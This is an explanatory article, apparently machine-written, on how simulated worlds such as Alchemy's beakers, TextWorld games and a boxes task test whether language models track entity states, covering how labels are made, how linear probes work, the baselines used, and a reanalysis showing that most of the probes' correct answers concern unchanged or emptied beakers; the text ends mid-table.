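# Simulated worlds described in natural language as tests of whether language models track entities and states

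## Worlds, states and the text that narrates them

Entity tracking means working out from a text where each thing is and what it is like after the events described so far. For example, a cook reading a recipe knows that the eggs are in the bowl because they were added two sentences earlier. To test whether language models do this too, researchers often build a small artificial world, such as a few boxes with objects in them or a row of beakers of coloured liquid. A computer program, the simulator, runs the world and records its exact state at every moment, while English sentences describe what happens. Researchers can then check the model against this record.

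A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. In the simplest case, it is trained only on words, never on the situations they describe, and some critics conclude that such a network cannot represent meaning at all. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested this claim by searching inside two models for a record of which beaker held what and which chest was open. Later researchers have both used and criticized their method.

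### The parts of a simulated world

A simulated world consists of entities, a state, operations, and a step that turns all this into English. The entities are things such as boxes, keys, rooms and a player. The state is the complete list of facts that hold at one moment. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, a complete situation makes every statement of the form *locked(door)* or *contains(chest, key)* either true or false. A state label is the recorded value of one such fact.

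An operation is an event that changes the state in a fixed way. For example, in one state of the household text game *ALFWorld* (2020), the player is at a microwave, a mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed. The operation "open microwave" replaces the fact *closed* with the fact *open* and changes nothing else. Box worlds work the same way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three operations for them. "Put" adds a new object to a box, "remove" takes one out, and "move" removes an object from one box and then adds it to another. If s₀ is the initial state and oᵢ is the i-th operation, the simulator computes sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, oᵢ), where f is a rule that the programmer wrote in advance, so determining the new state requires no judgement.

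A world with three boxes and three objects (a key, a watch and an apple), where each object is always in exactly one box, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Three state labels, one per object, are enough to identify the actual state.

| Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key and the watch are in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2, and Box 3 is empty. | key, watch | apple | empty |
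| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. | watch | apple, key | empty |
| Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 3. | watch | key | apple |

At the end, Box 2 holds only the key. No single sentence states this, and a reader needs all three to work it out.

These sentences come from templates, fixed patterns such as "Move the … from … to …" into which a program inserts names. A person giving directions to a friend, with the same boxes in view, would be looser:

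> Put the key in with the apple. Then stick the apple in the empty one.

Neither sentence names a box. "The empty one" picks out Box 3 only because of how things stand at that moment, so a reader who has lost track of the boxes cannot follow the instruction either. Here are the same events as a short story:

> Nina kept three boxes in a row on the shelf above her desk. The first held her house key and an old watch, the second held an apple, and the third was empty. She was tired of hearing the key scrape against the watch, so one morning she put the key in with the apple. By evening the key smelled of fruit, so she moved the apple to the empty box.

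The story is several times longer, and much of it (the shelf, the scraping, the smell) does not change the simulator's record. The labels are the same in all three versions. After Nina's first move, the key and the apple are in Box 2 and the watch is in Box 1. After her second move, the apple is in Box 3.

That sameness makes rewording useful as a test. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, argue that the ability to track entities should be largely independent of wording. A model that handles the templates but fails on the story may have learned only the templates. Alternatively, it may have tracked the boxes correctly but failed at coreference resolution, the matching of phrases like "the empty one" to the right thing, which Kim and Schuster treat as separate from tracking.

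### Labels made before the text and after it

In the example, the simulator ran first and the wording came afterwards. Most settings in this field work in that order, with either a program or people writing the text. In Kim and Schuster's boxes task, a program fills in templates. The game generator in *TextWorld* (2018) uses a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of parts. In *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) used a program to produce a sequence of world states and paid online workers to describe what had happened between each state and the next. For Alchemy, the beaker world, the workers wrote instructions as terse as "mix" and "throw the rest out". Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, generated short stories from templates.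 They allowed only events in which somebody picks up, carries or puts down an object, because these leave no doubt about where the object ends up.

Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, built the ProPara dataset in the opposite order, starting with text and having people work out the states. Online workers wrote 488 paragraphs about 183 processes in answer to prompts such as "What happens during photosynthesis?". Expert annotators then drew up a grid for each paragraph, with a column for every entity that changes and a row for the state after each sentence, and marked where entities come into being or cease to exist. Five workers independently filled in the entities' locations, using either a phrase from the paragraph or "unknown". Their average pairwise agreement was 0.67.

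Everyday how-to articles are harder still. For *A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text*, Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2020) took 810 articles from WikiHow and asked workers to list up to six changes for each step. Cutting a potato in half changes the potato's shape, but it also makes the knife wet and dirty. About 40% of the annotated entities never appear in the article. Three other workers judged whether each change was valid, and a majority vote cut the list from 33,065 changes to 29,928.

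A label set before the text is written is certain as a fact about the simulator, but the text may fail to convey it. *TextWorld* acknowledges that the text of such games can leave out part of the underlying state or describe it ambiguously. The fair target is then the information state, the set of all states compatible with the text so far, in which some facts will be unknown. A label added after the text is a reader's inference about something written without a simulator in mind, so if a model disagrees with it, the reader may be wrong.

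### Activations, probes and baselines

Researchers can use the labels to study what happens inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often hundreds or thousands long, called the token's activations. In the common left-to-right design, these can depend on everything before the token. The activations at the last word of the box example could therefore in principle encode the fact that the key is in Box 2, but nobody can tell by looking at the numbers.

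A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a state label from a language model's activations. Suppose the label is the box that holds the key. The researcher runs the model over a few thousand box texts, saves the activations *h* at a chosen token, and pairs each *h* with the box recorded by the simulator. A linear probe computes a score for each box, *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the box with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights *w* and constants *b* but leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests whether the probe also picks the right box for texts outside its training set.

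Suppose the probe recovers the correct state 80% of the time. That score means very little alone, because a probe can reach it in several ways without any tracking in the model. One way is to exploit lopsided labels, since many objects never move. In the three-box example, two of the three objects are still in their original places after the first operation, and one of three after the second. A probe that recovered only the placements in the opening sentence would get half of these six labels right. With more boxes and the same two operations, a larger share of the objects would stay in place and that probe's score would rise.

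The probe may also do the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. When they probed for parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A larger probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the larger one can memorise nearly anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about the model.

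A third check is to probe a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still passes along some information about its input. In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on move sequences from the game of Othello without showing it a board or the rules. They probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on a random one. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network, against 26.2% at the same layer of the random one. The probe's own capacity cannot explain this result, since the same kind of probe fails on the random network.

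Word association is a tougher baseline than random weights. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines the finding that probes can recover the geographical coordinates of real places from a language model. Llama-2-7B accounted for 89% to 90% of the variation in coordinates, only about 10 percentage points more than the 79% reached by simple vectors trained on Wikipedia.

When a linear probe fails, it shows only that a property is not linearly readable at the place probed, a consensus view that *Excess Separability* (2026) restates. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) provides an example from Othello-GPT. It relabelled the squares from the point of view of the player to move, as "mine", "yours" and "empty", and found that the board was linearly readable with these labels. Earlier work had missed this because of the state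 labels it chose.

### Decoding a state, using it, answering correctly

A probe can show that a state is decodable, but not whether the model uses that information, because the probe is a separate classifier that plays no part in the model's computation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the model's task. They found that a probe could still learn to predict that property.

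An experimenter has to intervene to show that a network uses the information a probe finds in it. In the Othello study, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. This held even for boards that no legal game can reach. These results are good evidence that the network's choice of moves depends on the information the probe found.

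Researchers can use a model's behaviour alone to test whether it answers correctly. They might give it the box text and ask it to complete "Box 3 contains the", where the correct word is "apple". But a model could produce that word by copying the object from the last sentence that mentions Box 3, without tracking what is in the other boxes. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Drożdż and Heilbron compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Tuning raised accuracy on open questions by up to 52 percentage points, but it did not make the models better at giving the correct continuation a higher probability than a wrong one. The untuned models had evidently been tracking more than their written answers showed.

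### Why describe the world in words

In Othello, the sequence of moves determines the board exactly. The Othello-GPT result has held up, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended it to seven language models. But Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and a token always means the same square. The vocabulary has no pronouns, synonyms or phrases like "the empty one", so the game doesn't test whether a network can work out a state from English.

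Web text, the ordinary human writing that makes up most of a language model's training data, comes with no record of the world states it describes. No simulator generated the events in a news report or a forum post. Tandon and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 12% of what people understand from text is stated explicitly. Annotators would have to supply the rest, and they would run into the same kind of disagreements as the ProPara workers.

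At the end of the Othello paper, Li and colleagues proposed simulated worlds described in English as a stepping stone from board games to natural language. A generator that maps world states onto sentences would keep the control of a board game while producing text closer to natural language. Researchers can also keep the events fixed and change only the wording, from "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" to the version with Nina and her shelf, to see when the model stops tracking where the key is.

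## How Alchemy, TextWorld and the boxes task produce text and labels

Much of the research on entity tracking uses three simulated worlds. Alchemy has beakers of coloured liquid, TextWorld generates adventure games set in a house, and the boxes task involves moving everyday objects between numbered boxes. In all three, a program computes the state, but the sentences come from different sources.

### Alchemy

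Long and colleagues released Alchemy in 2016 as part of SCONE, a dataset for training semantic parsers, which translate English instructions into commands a computer can run. In 2021, Li and colleagues adapted Alchemy to test whether a language model's activations encode the state of the world described in the text.

The Alchemy world is a row of seven beakers. Each holds up to four units of liquid, and each unit has one of six colours. In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, Toshniwal (2022) counts 210 possible states for a beaker, the number of ways to choose up to four units from six colours when order does not matter. Seven beakers then have 210⁷ possible states, or about 18 quadrillion, so training data can include only a tiny fraction of them.

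Alchemy has three operations. "Pour" moves liquid from one beaker to another, "drain" removes liquid, and "mix" turns a beaker's contents brown without changing the amount. In *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, Suhr and Artzi (2018) treat each beaker as a stack and build all three operations from two actions, removing the top unit and adding a new one on top. Pouring two green units into another beaker takes two removals and two additions. Mixing three units takes three removals, followed by three additions of brown units.

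Long and colleagues' program started from a random state, picked an operation that was possible in that state and applied it. It repeated this until it had applied five operations, which gave a sequence of six states. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw the six states and wrote an instruction describing each change. Labelling is trivial because each instruction's label is the state that followed the change. The label for the third instruction, for example, is the fourth state.

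The researchers wanted instructions that depend on earlier ones, but had trouble getting them at first because workers had little reason to write "it" when "beaker 2" is clearer and hardly longer. To encourage pronouns and omissions, the program is more likely to choose operations and beakers that it has used recently. If it has just used beaker 2, the next operation is more likely to drain beaker 2 than beaker 5.

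This partly worked. Suhr and Artzi checked 30 sequences by hand and found an average of 1.4 phrases per sequence that referred back to an earlier instruction. Most were pronouns, as in "mix it", but workers also wrote "same with the last beaker" and "same for one more unit". In four cases they left out the beaker.

One worker's sequence begins with "Throw out red beaker", "Pour last beaker into green one" and "It turns brown". The third sentence describes the result of mixing, and the reader has to work out which beaker "it" is. The fourth sentence is "Pour first beaker into brown one", where "brown one" is the beaker the worker called "green one" two sentences earlier. A reader who had not updated its colour would find no brown beaker.

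Long and colleagues count 4,560 sequences averaging 39.9 words each, or about eight words per instruction. The version Suhr and Artzi describe has 3,657 sequences for training, 245 for development (checking a model while building it) and 899 for the final test. The vocabulary is 695 words, which is tiny for text written by people.

The labels are exact records of what the worker saw, but a worker can still describe a change badly. Suhr and Artzi examined fifty of their model's mistakes in each part of SCONE and attributed 2 in Alchemy, 19 in Scene and 12 in Tangrams to an ambiguous instruction or a wrong label. These counts cover only the model's mistakes, so they do not give the error rate of the whole dataset, but they suggest that Alchemy has the fewest of these problems.

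SCONE records the states but not the operations that produced them. Stanford NLP's *SCONE Sequential CONtext-dependent Execution dataset*, the dataset's web page, gives the example of a system that reads "drain X beaker" and learns only that the second beaker is now empty. The unknown word X could be "second", a colour or a pronoun. This ambiguity makes learning harder for a semantic parser, which has to work out what each word means. It matters much less in a test of entity tracking, where researchers compare only the states.

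#### The opening sentence

A worker could see the beakers, but a language model gets only text, and a text that starts with "Throw out red beaker" doesn't specify how many beakers there are or what is in them. Li and colleagues therefore began every sequence with a description of the initial state, always in the form "the first beaker has [amount] [color]", and so on through the seventh beaker. They kept the 3,657 training and 245 development sequences.

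Kim and Schuster illustrate the result with a shortened version that has three beakers. The first has 1 green, the second has 2 red and the third has 3 red. Two instructions follow:

> Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix.

The last red beaker is the third, so the first instruction empties it into beaker 1, which then holds one green unit and three red ones. "Mix" must refer to beaker 1, which has just received the liquid. The final labels are 4 brown, 2 red and empty, although the words "4 brown" don't appear in the text.

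The opening sentence lets a reader work out what each beaker contains after every instruction, so only one state is compatible with the text at each step. Li and colleagues trained their language models to predict each instruction from the opening sentence and the earlier instructions.

The rigid form of the opening sentence also makes each beaker's description easy to locate. The models split "beaker" into two tokens, "be" and "aker", so each description takes up eight tokens, including the comma. If the count starts at zero, the fourth beaker's description occupies tokens 24 to 31, and a researcher can probe those tokens for the beaker's state.

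Li and colleagues also made a synthetic version of Alchemy, with 3,600 training and 500 development examples, in which a program wrote the instructions from a fixed template. They needed it for an experiment in which the model wrote its own instructions, because a program can easily check whether "drain 2 from beaker 3" is possible in a given state but would have difficulty checking "throw the rest out".

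### TextWorld

TextWorld is a software library from Microsoft Research that generates text adventure games. Its creators built it to train agents, which are programs that learn to play by typing commands such as "open fridge" and reading the replies. Because the software runs the game, it always has a record of the full state, including whatever the player has not found yet.

*TextWorld* writes a state as a list of facts. If the player, P, is in a kitchen with a closed fridge that contains an apple, the list is at(P, kitchen), at(fridge, kitchen), closed(fridge) and in(apple, fridge).

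Each command has a rule that lists the facts it needs and the facts it produces. The rules come from linear logic, in which using a fact can also use it up. When the player takes the apple, in(apple, I) replaces the fact in(apple, fridge), where I is the player's inventory. The command also needs some facts that it leaves unchanged, such as the fridge being open.

| Command | Needed and kept | Removed | Added |
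|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | player and fridge are both in the kitchen | closed(fridge) | open(fridge) |
| take apple from fridge | player and fridge are both in the kitchen; fridge is open | in(apple, fridge) | in(apple, I) |
| eat apple | none | in(apple, I) | eaten(apple) |

The software can list all the currently possible commands by comparing the current facts with every rule. In the kitchen above, "open fridge" is possible and "take apple from fridge" is not, because the fridge is closed. Once the fridge is open, the player can take the apple or close the fridge again.

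In the version that *TextWorld* describes, a command always has the same effect in the same state. There are no other characters and no events that happen on their own, such as a door locking after ten turns, so every change to the state results from a command the player typed.

#### Building a game

To generate a game, the software first lays out rooms with a random walk, a path on a grid where each step goes in a random direction. The user chooses the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether the rooms have doors between them. The software then spreads objects evenly across the rooms. Portable objects can go on the floor, on a surface, inside a container or into the player's inventory.

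TextWorld also creates a quest, a chain of commands in which each command depends on a fact that the previous one produced. It can build this chain backwards from the ending. For example, to make a quest that ends with eating an apple, it puts the player in the kitchen with the apple in hand, then creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and closes the door. The game starts from there, and the player can certainly win because the software has worked through the solution in reverse.

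The words come from context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces a symbol with words or further symbols regardless of what surrounds it. Object names, room descriptions and instructions to the player each have their own grammar. For a red box, the grammar may use the pattern "There is a [object-noun] here. It is [object-adjective]." and fill in "box" and "red". A room's description joins the descriptions of the objects in it and changes when they do. If the player opens a chest, the next description of the room will state that the chest is open and list its contents.

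Names usually combine a random adjective with a random noun, but some adjectives are clues. For example, a red key opens a red chest. Users can also set the grammar to group similar objects, use pronouns, or refer to something by its properties, as in "the red edible thing".

TextWorld can describe the same game in very different words. Its "house" theme imitates a modern home, sometimes oddly, as in "You see a yellow passkey on the saucepan." Its "basic" theme removes nearly all variety, and the corresponding sentence is "The adj44 stand9 holds a C-key." The house theme also adds chatter unrelated to the state, such as "Isn't TextWorld just the best?" Neither theme reads much like a story, and *TextWorld* lists continuity between sentences among its limitations because it is hard to ensure with a context-free grammar.

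#### From games to transcripts

To produce text for a language model to read, Li and colleagues had programs play the games and kept the transcripts. They used a ready-made game, documented in TextWorld's *A Simple Game*, in which the player has to find the right food in a typical house and cook it. Every world has the same map, with a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen, a living room, a backyard and a garden, and only the arrangement of the objects changes.

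Three artificial players went through each world. One played perfectly, and the other two mixed perfect moves with runs of random ones. The random moves, such as opening the wrong drawer or carrying things around for no reason, add many states to the transcripts that a perfect player would never reach. Li and colleagues sampled 4,000 transcripts from 79 worlds for training and 500 from 9 other worlds for development.

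A TextWorld transcript begins with a description of the room the player is in and the objects visible there. Commands then alternate with the game's replies, which can be very short. The game replies "Taken." whether the player takes a key or an apple, so the reader also needs the command to know what moved.

After each command, TextWorld lists every true fact, and any fact not on the list is false. Some facts are properties of one thing, such as open(chest), and others are relations between two things, such as in(key, chest). But if a player starts in the bedroom and has not yet seen the kitchen, the transcript may not show whether the refrigerator is there. Li and colleagues therefore added a third label, "unknown", which they assigned with the help of a separately trained model.

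The fixed map makes these transcripts a weaker test. The kitchen is in the same direction from the bedroom in every world, so a model can learn this during training and never has to work it out from the text. The position of a key that the player has just picked up is a much better test because it depends on the moves in that game.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed their task specifically to test entity tracking, and its world is much simpler. They describe a world as W = (O, n, m, e). The objects come from the set O, there are n boxes, no box can hold more than m objects, and each box starts with e objects on average. In their main dataset, O contains 100 nouns for things that could plausibly fit in a box, such as "book", "rock" and "brain". There are 7 boxes, each of which can hold up to 3 objects and starts with 2 on average.

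A program can rebuild the dataset in a few steps:

1. Draw a random initial state and describe it in one long sentence ("Box 0 contains the painting, Box 1 contains the bell, …").
2. Draw a random operation (move, remove or put) that is valid in the current state.
3. Describe the operation with a template, such as "Put the car into Box 1.", and update the state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 12 operations.
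5. Before the first operation and after each of the 12, ask for the contents of every box.

The last step gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. Each question is a text that ends mid-sentence, such as "Box 6 contains", and the model has to complete the sentence. The answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others, in any order.

In one of Kim and Schuster's examples, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife. Five operations follow, and two affect this box: "Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4" and "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6." The other three put a gift into Box 5, put milk into Box 4, and take a mirror and a sheet out of Box 3. The correct answer for Box 6 is the guitar and the knife. The knife appears only in the opening sentence and the guitar's arrival only in a later one, so copying either sentence would give a wrong answer.

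Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios and used 990 for training, 220 for development and 990 for testing. Each scenario has 91 questions, for a total of 200,200, but these provide less independent evidence than the total suggests because all the questions about a scenario share the same events. Seven of the 91 concern the boxes before any operation. Since an operation changes at most two boxes, at least five of the seven boxes still have their original contents after the first operation.

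Two design decisions prevent models from using simple shortcuts. No operation empties a box without listing its contents, because a model given such an instruction could ignore everything before it. Kim and Schuster also gave each initial state a signature, the number of objects in each box, so 2111111 means two objects in the first box and one in each of the rest. If an initial description in the training data differed from one in the test data only in the names of the objects, a model could memorise the pattern and swap in the new nouns, so they used the signatures to rule out such pairs. They also built versions with different wording and with instructions that depend on the context.

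### The three settings compared

| | Alchemy | TextWorld transcripts | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words | Crowd workers wrote the instructions; a program wrote the opening sentence | A grammar wrote the descriptions; artificial players chose the commands | A program filled in templates |
| Where the labels come from | The states that the workers saw before they wrote | The game's own list of facts, plus a trained model for "unknown" | The state that the program computed after each operation |
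| Is everything visible? | Yes, thanks to the opening sentence | No; rooms the player has not entered and closed containers stay hidden | Yes |
| Other skills needed | Arithmetic, colour mixing, working out what "it" means | Navigation, piecing together facts from distant parts of the text | Very few |
| Size | 3,657 training and 245 development sequences | 4,000 transcripts from 79 worlds and 500 from 9 | 2,200 scenarios with 91 questions each |

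The extra skills complicate comparisons of the three. Suppose a beaker holds two units of red, one more is poured in, and a model answers "4 red". The model may have tracked the liquid to the right beaker but added wrongly. Kim and Schuster mention this problem with Alchemy, and their boxes task never requires a model to add amounts or work out the colour of a mixture. A wrong answer about a box is therefore more likely to come from poor tracking, though they caution that it could also come from a failure in another ability, such as combining the parts of a sentence correctly.

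In TextWorld, some facts are much harder to infer from the text than others. As Li and colleagues point out, the single command "put key in drawer" establishes that the key is in the drawer. To infer that the kitchen is east of the bedroom, a reader has to notice that the player was in the bedroom, went east and arrived in the kitchen, possibly with many other commands along the way.

Of the three, only Alchemy uses instructions written by people, and these have the pronouns and omissions of ordinary speech. But eight-word commands with a vocabulary of 695 words are still very different from web text. TextWorld has more kinds of facts and leaves some of them unstated, as real texts do, though its prose is assembled from parts. The boxes text is the most monotonous, but it leaves the least doubt about the right answer.

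Most people probably cannot keep track of seven boxes and twelve operations in their heads, but Kim and Schuster argue that this does not make the test unfair. The language models they tested can look back at any earlier word, like a person reading from a page. Kim and Schuster did not run a formal study with human readers, but they report that they had no trouble answering the questions themselves with the description in front of them.

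## What linear probes recover, and how much of it is tracking

Much of the later work on simulated worlds responds to Li and colleagues' 2021 experiments on Alchemy and TextWorld. They trained a linear probe on two language models and found that it gave the correct contents of about three quarters of the beakers in Alchemy. Two years later, Kim and Schuster re-examined those predictions and found that nearly all the correct ones concerned beakers that had the same contents as at the start or had ended up empty.

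### The models and the probe

The two models were small versions of BART and T5, with 139 million and 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). T5 had been pretrained on a large collection of web pages, and BART on a large collection of web pages, news and books. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, continuing their training on a narrower set of texts. Without being given any state labels, the models learned to produce the next instruction in Alchemy, and the next command and the game's reply in TextWorld.

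BART and T5 each have an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which uses those activations to write the output. The encoder reads the whole input at once, so the activations at one word can depend on later words. Li and colleagues relied on this when they looked for a beaker's final contents at the tokens that describe its initial contents. If the text begins with "the third beaker has 3 red" and a later instruction empties that beaker, the activations at "3 red" can reflect that. This is impossible in a left-to-right model, where the activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. In newer left-to-right models, Tang and colleagues found that linear probes at the last token recover the contents of the box in the question but not those of all the boxes.

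After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a probe with three parts:

1. The *proposition embedder* turns a possible fact into a list of numbers. For the fact that beaker 3 holds two units of red, it feeds the encoder the sentence "the third beaker has 2 red" and averages the activations over the tokens of that sentence.
2. The *localizer* chooses where in the text to look. For a fact about beaker 3, it takes the eight tokens of that beaker's initial description and averages their activations.
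3. The *classifier* compares the two averages and decides whether the fact is true.

In symbols, let *e(v, c)* be the embedder's output for "the third beaker has *v c*", where *v* is an amount and *c* a colour, and let *h* be the localizer's output for beaker 3. The classifier computes

score(*v*, *c*) = *e(v, c)* · (*W h* + *b*)

for every candidate, and the probe predicts the amount and colour with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights *W* and the constants *b*.

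The TextWorld probe is similar, but its localizer averages over every mention of an entity in the transcript. For a relation such as *in(key, chest)*, it uses the mentions of both the key and the chest. The classifier then computes three scores for each fact: true, false and unknown.

The probe's accuracy depends heavily on the embedder. Li and colleagues also described each candidate with hand-made features (the beaker's position and the number of units of each colour), which a small neural network converted into the right format. The share of beakers that the BART probe got right fell from 75.0% to 45.7%. The contents are therefore linearly readable only relative to the model's own encoding of English descriptions.

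This design also makes a beaker's state easier to recover when it hasn't changed. The candidate sentence "the third beaker has 3 red" has the same form as the opening description, and the localizer selects the tokens where that description appears. If the beaker still has its initial contents, the probe can succeed by matching the candidate sentence to nearly identical text.

### Scores and baselines

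Li and colleagues measured entity exact match, the share of entities for which every predicted fact is correct, and state exact match, the share of whole states predicted without a mistake. In TextWorld, entity exact match also counts pairs of entities, to cover the relations between them. In Alchemy, a state counts as correct only if all seven beakers are right.

| | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, state | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, state |
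|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| BART, pretrained only | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.1% | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| No change: always predict the initial state | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
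| No language model: always predict the entity's most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

For T5 in Alchemy, the probe gets 75.5% of individual beakers right, but it gets all seven right in only 14.3% of texts. Independent mistakes would produce about the same gap. If each beaker is right with probability 0.755, all seven are right with probability 0.755⁷, or 14.0%. The same calculation for BART gives 13.3%, well above the actual 7.6%, so BART's mistakes must be spread over more of the texts than independent mistakes would be.

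The no-change rule, which predicts that every beaker stays as it was, gets 62.7% of beakers right. It never gets a complete state right, because an instruction normally changes at least one beaker.

In Alchemy, the trained models beat these baselines by a modest margin. T5's entity score is 12.8 percentage points above the no-change rule and 10.6 above the network with random weights. In TextWorld, the lead over random weights is 22.4 points on the entity score, and the whole-state score is 53.8%, compared with 11.3% for random weights.

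Most of the lead comes from pretraining. A probe still recovers the correct state of 74.1% of beakers from T5 without fine-tuning, but does no better than the no-change rule on a network trained only on Alchemy texts. Li and colleagues concluded that the models learned to represent situations mainly from general text, and that fine-tuning on the small worlds added relatively little. Fine-tuning did raise T5's whole-state score in Alchemy from 4.3% to 14.3%, which somewhat qualifies that conclusion.

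They also considered a simpler explanation, that the probe matches words in the text to words in the label. In TextWorld, "You close the chest" shares a word with the fact *closed(chest)*, but only about half of the commands share any word with a fact they affect. For Alchemy, they used the no-change rule as the check, because a correct description of a beaker repeats the opening sentence only if the beaker is unchanged. This check doesn't rule out learned word associations, since a probe can learn that "drain" predicts "empty" even though the two words share no letters.

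### Which tokens carry the state

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token position in the opening description to find out where the encoder stores a beaker's contents. They tested the eight tokens about the beaker itself and the corresponding tokens about its neighbours. The probes did best on the beaker's own tokens, especially the colour word. On tokens about a neighbouring beaker, they barely beat the 32.4% achieved by always predicting the most frequent final state.

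So the encoder does not spread the contents of every beaker over the whole row. But the result is weaker evidence for tracking than it may seem, because the colour word already names the initial colour, and 62.7% of beakers still have their initial contents. A probe that read only the initial contents would also do best on the colour word of the right beaker and badly everywhere else.

TextWorld has no fixed positions to compare, so Li and colleagues paired each entity with a random other one and tried to read the first entity's properties from mentions of the second. For example, they tried to read whether the chest was open from the mentions of an old key. This lowered entity exact match only from 94.6% to 93.2% with T5, and from 91.3% to 88.9% with BART. They describe the state as roughly local to mentions of the entity, to a degree that depends on the data and the model, but in TextWorld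 it is only slightly local. Either the encoder copies facts about the chest to many other words, or the probe gets most of these facts right without needing information about this particular chest.

The choice of mention made a bigger difference. T5's state exact match was 58.6% when the localizer used only the last mention of an entity, 51.5% when it used the first, and 53.8% when it used the average of all mentions. One would expect this pattern if the encoder updates its record as the story goes on, though the last mention is also closer to the command that changed something.

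The probe could recover a relation such as *in(key, chest)* from the mentions of the key alone or of the chest alone. With T5, it got all the relations in a state right 55.5% of the time using one entity and 54.4% using both, compared with 21.9% for random weights. With BART, it did better using both entities than one.

### Swapping the activations of one beaker

To test whether the model uses the information recovered by the probe, Li and colleagues combined activations from two texts in the template version of Alchemy and had the decoder continue from the result.

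Suppose beaker 1 starts with two units of green and beaker 2 with three of red. Text A consists of this opening description followed by "drain 2 from beaker 1", and text B has the same description followed by "drain 3 from beaker 2". The encoder processes both texts. The researchers then take the activations for text A and replace those at the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding ones from text B. No actual text produced this mixture. If the activations at each description encode the current contents of that beaker, the decoder should generate text consistent with both beakers being empty, with no instruction to drain, mix or pour from either.

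When T5 continued from the mixed activations, 75.4% of its instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% from text A and 29.1% from text B. BART's figures were lower but followed the same pattern, at 57.7% for the mixture, 20.4% for text A and 16.1% for text B.

After the swap, a quarter of T5's instructions still failed. Even without the swap, 7.0% of T5's continuations of text A were impossible given text A. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the experiment as tentative evidence that a model can form an approximate representation of the entities' state from text alone.

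Kim and Schuster object that the operation on the second beaker always drained it completely, so the transplanted activations always came from an empty beaker. The word "drain" may have changed the activations for the description of the beaker it refers to, and the decoder may have learned to avoid beakers with that change. To show that the model tracks state, the experiment would need operations that do not reveal the result. For example, researchers could transplant the activations for the description of a beaker that had just received two units from its neighbour and check whether the model then drains the new total.

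This objection does not undermine the causal result. The activations at a beaker's description affect what the decoder writes about that beaker, and moving them from one text to another carries over the information that the beaker is out of use. But in the Othello experiments, the researchers could set a square to different values, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. The beaker experiment tried only one value, "empty", which is also the only value that can be identified from a telltale word.

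### Most beakers do not need tracking

Kim and Schuster obtained the model outputs from Li and reanalyzed the Alchemy cases, sorting them by what a reader has to do to get them right. The probe had to give the contents of all seven beakers after every instruction, but an instruction affects at most two, so 62.7% of the beakers still had their initial contents. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and were now empty. Kim and Schuster call both groups trivial because a model can often get the first by copying the opening description and the second from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", without knowing what was in the beaker before.

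Together the trivial cases make up 87.6% of the total. The other 12.4% are beakers whose contents changed to something other than empty, such as those that received liquid from a neighbour or whose contents turned brown. The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial cases and 3.1% of the others.

| | Share of cases | Probe accuracy | Contribution to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% | 0.876 × 86.8 = 76.0 points |
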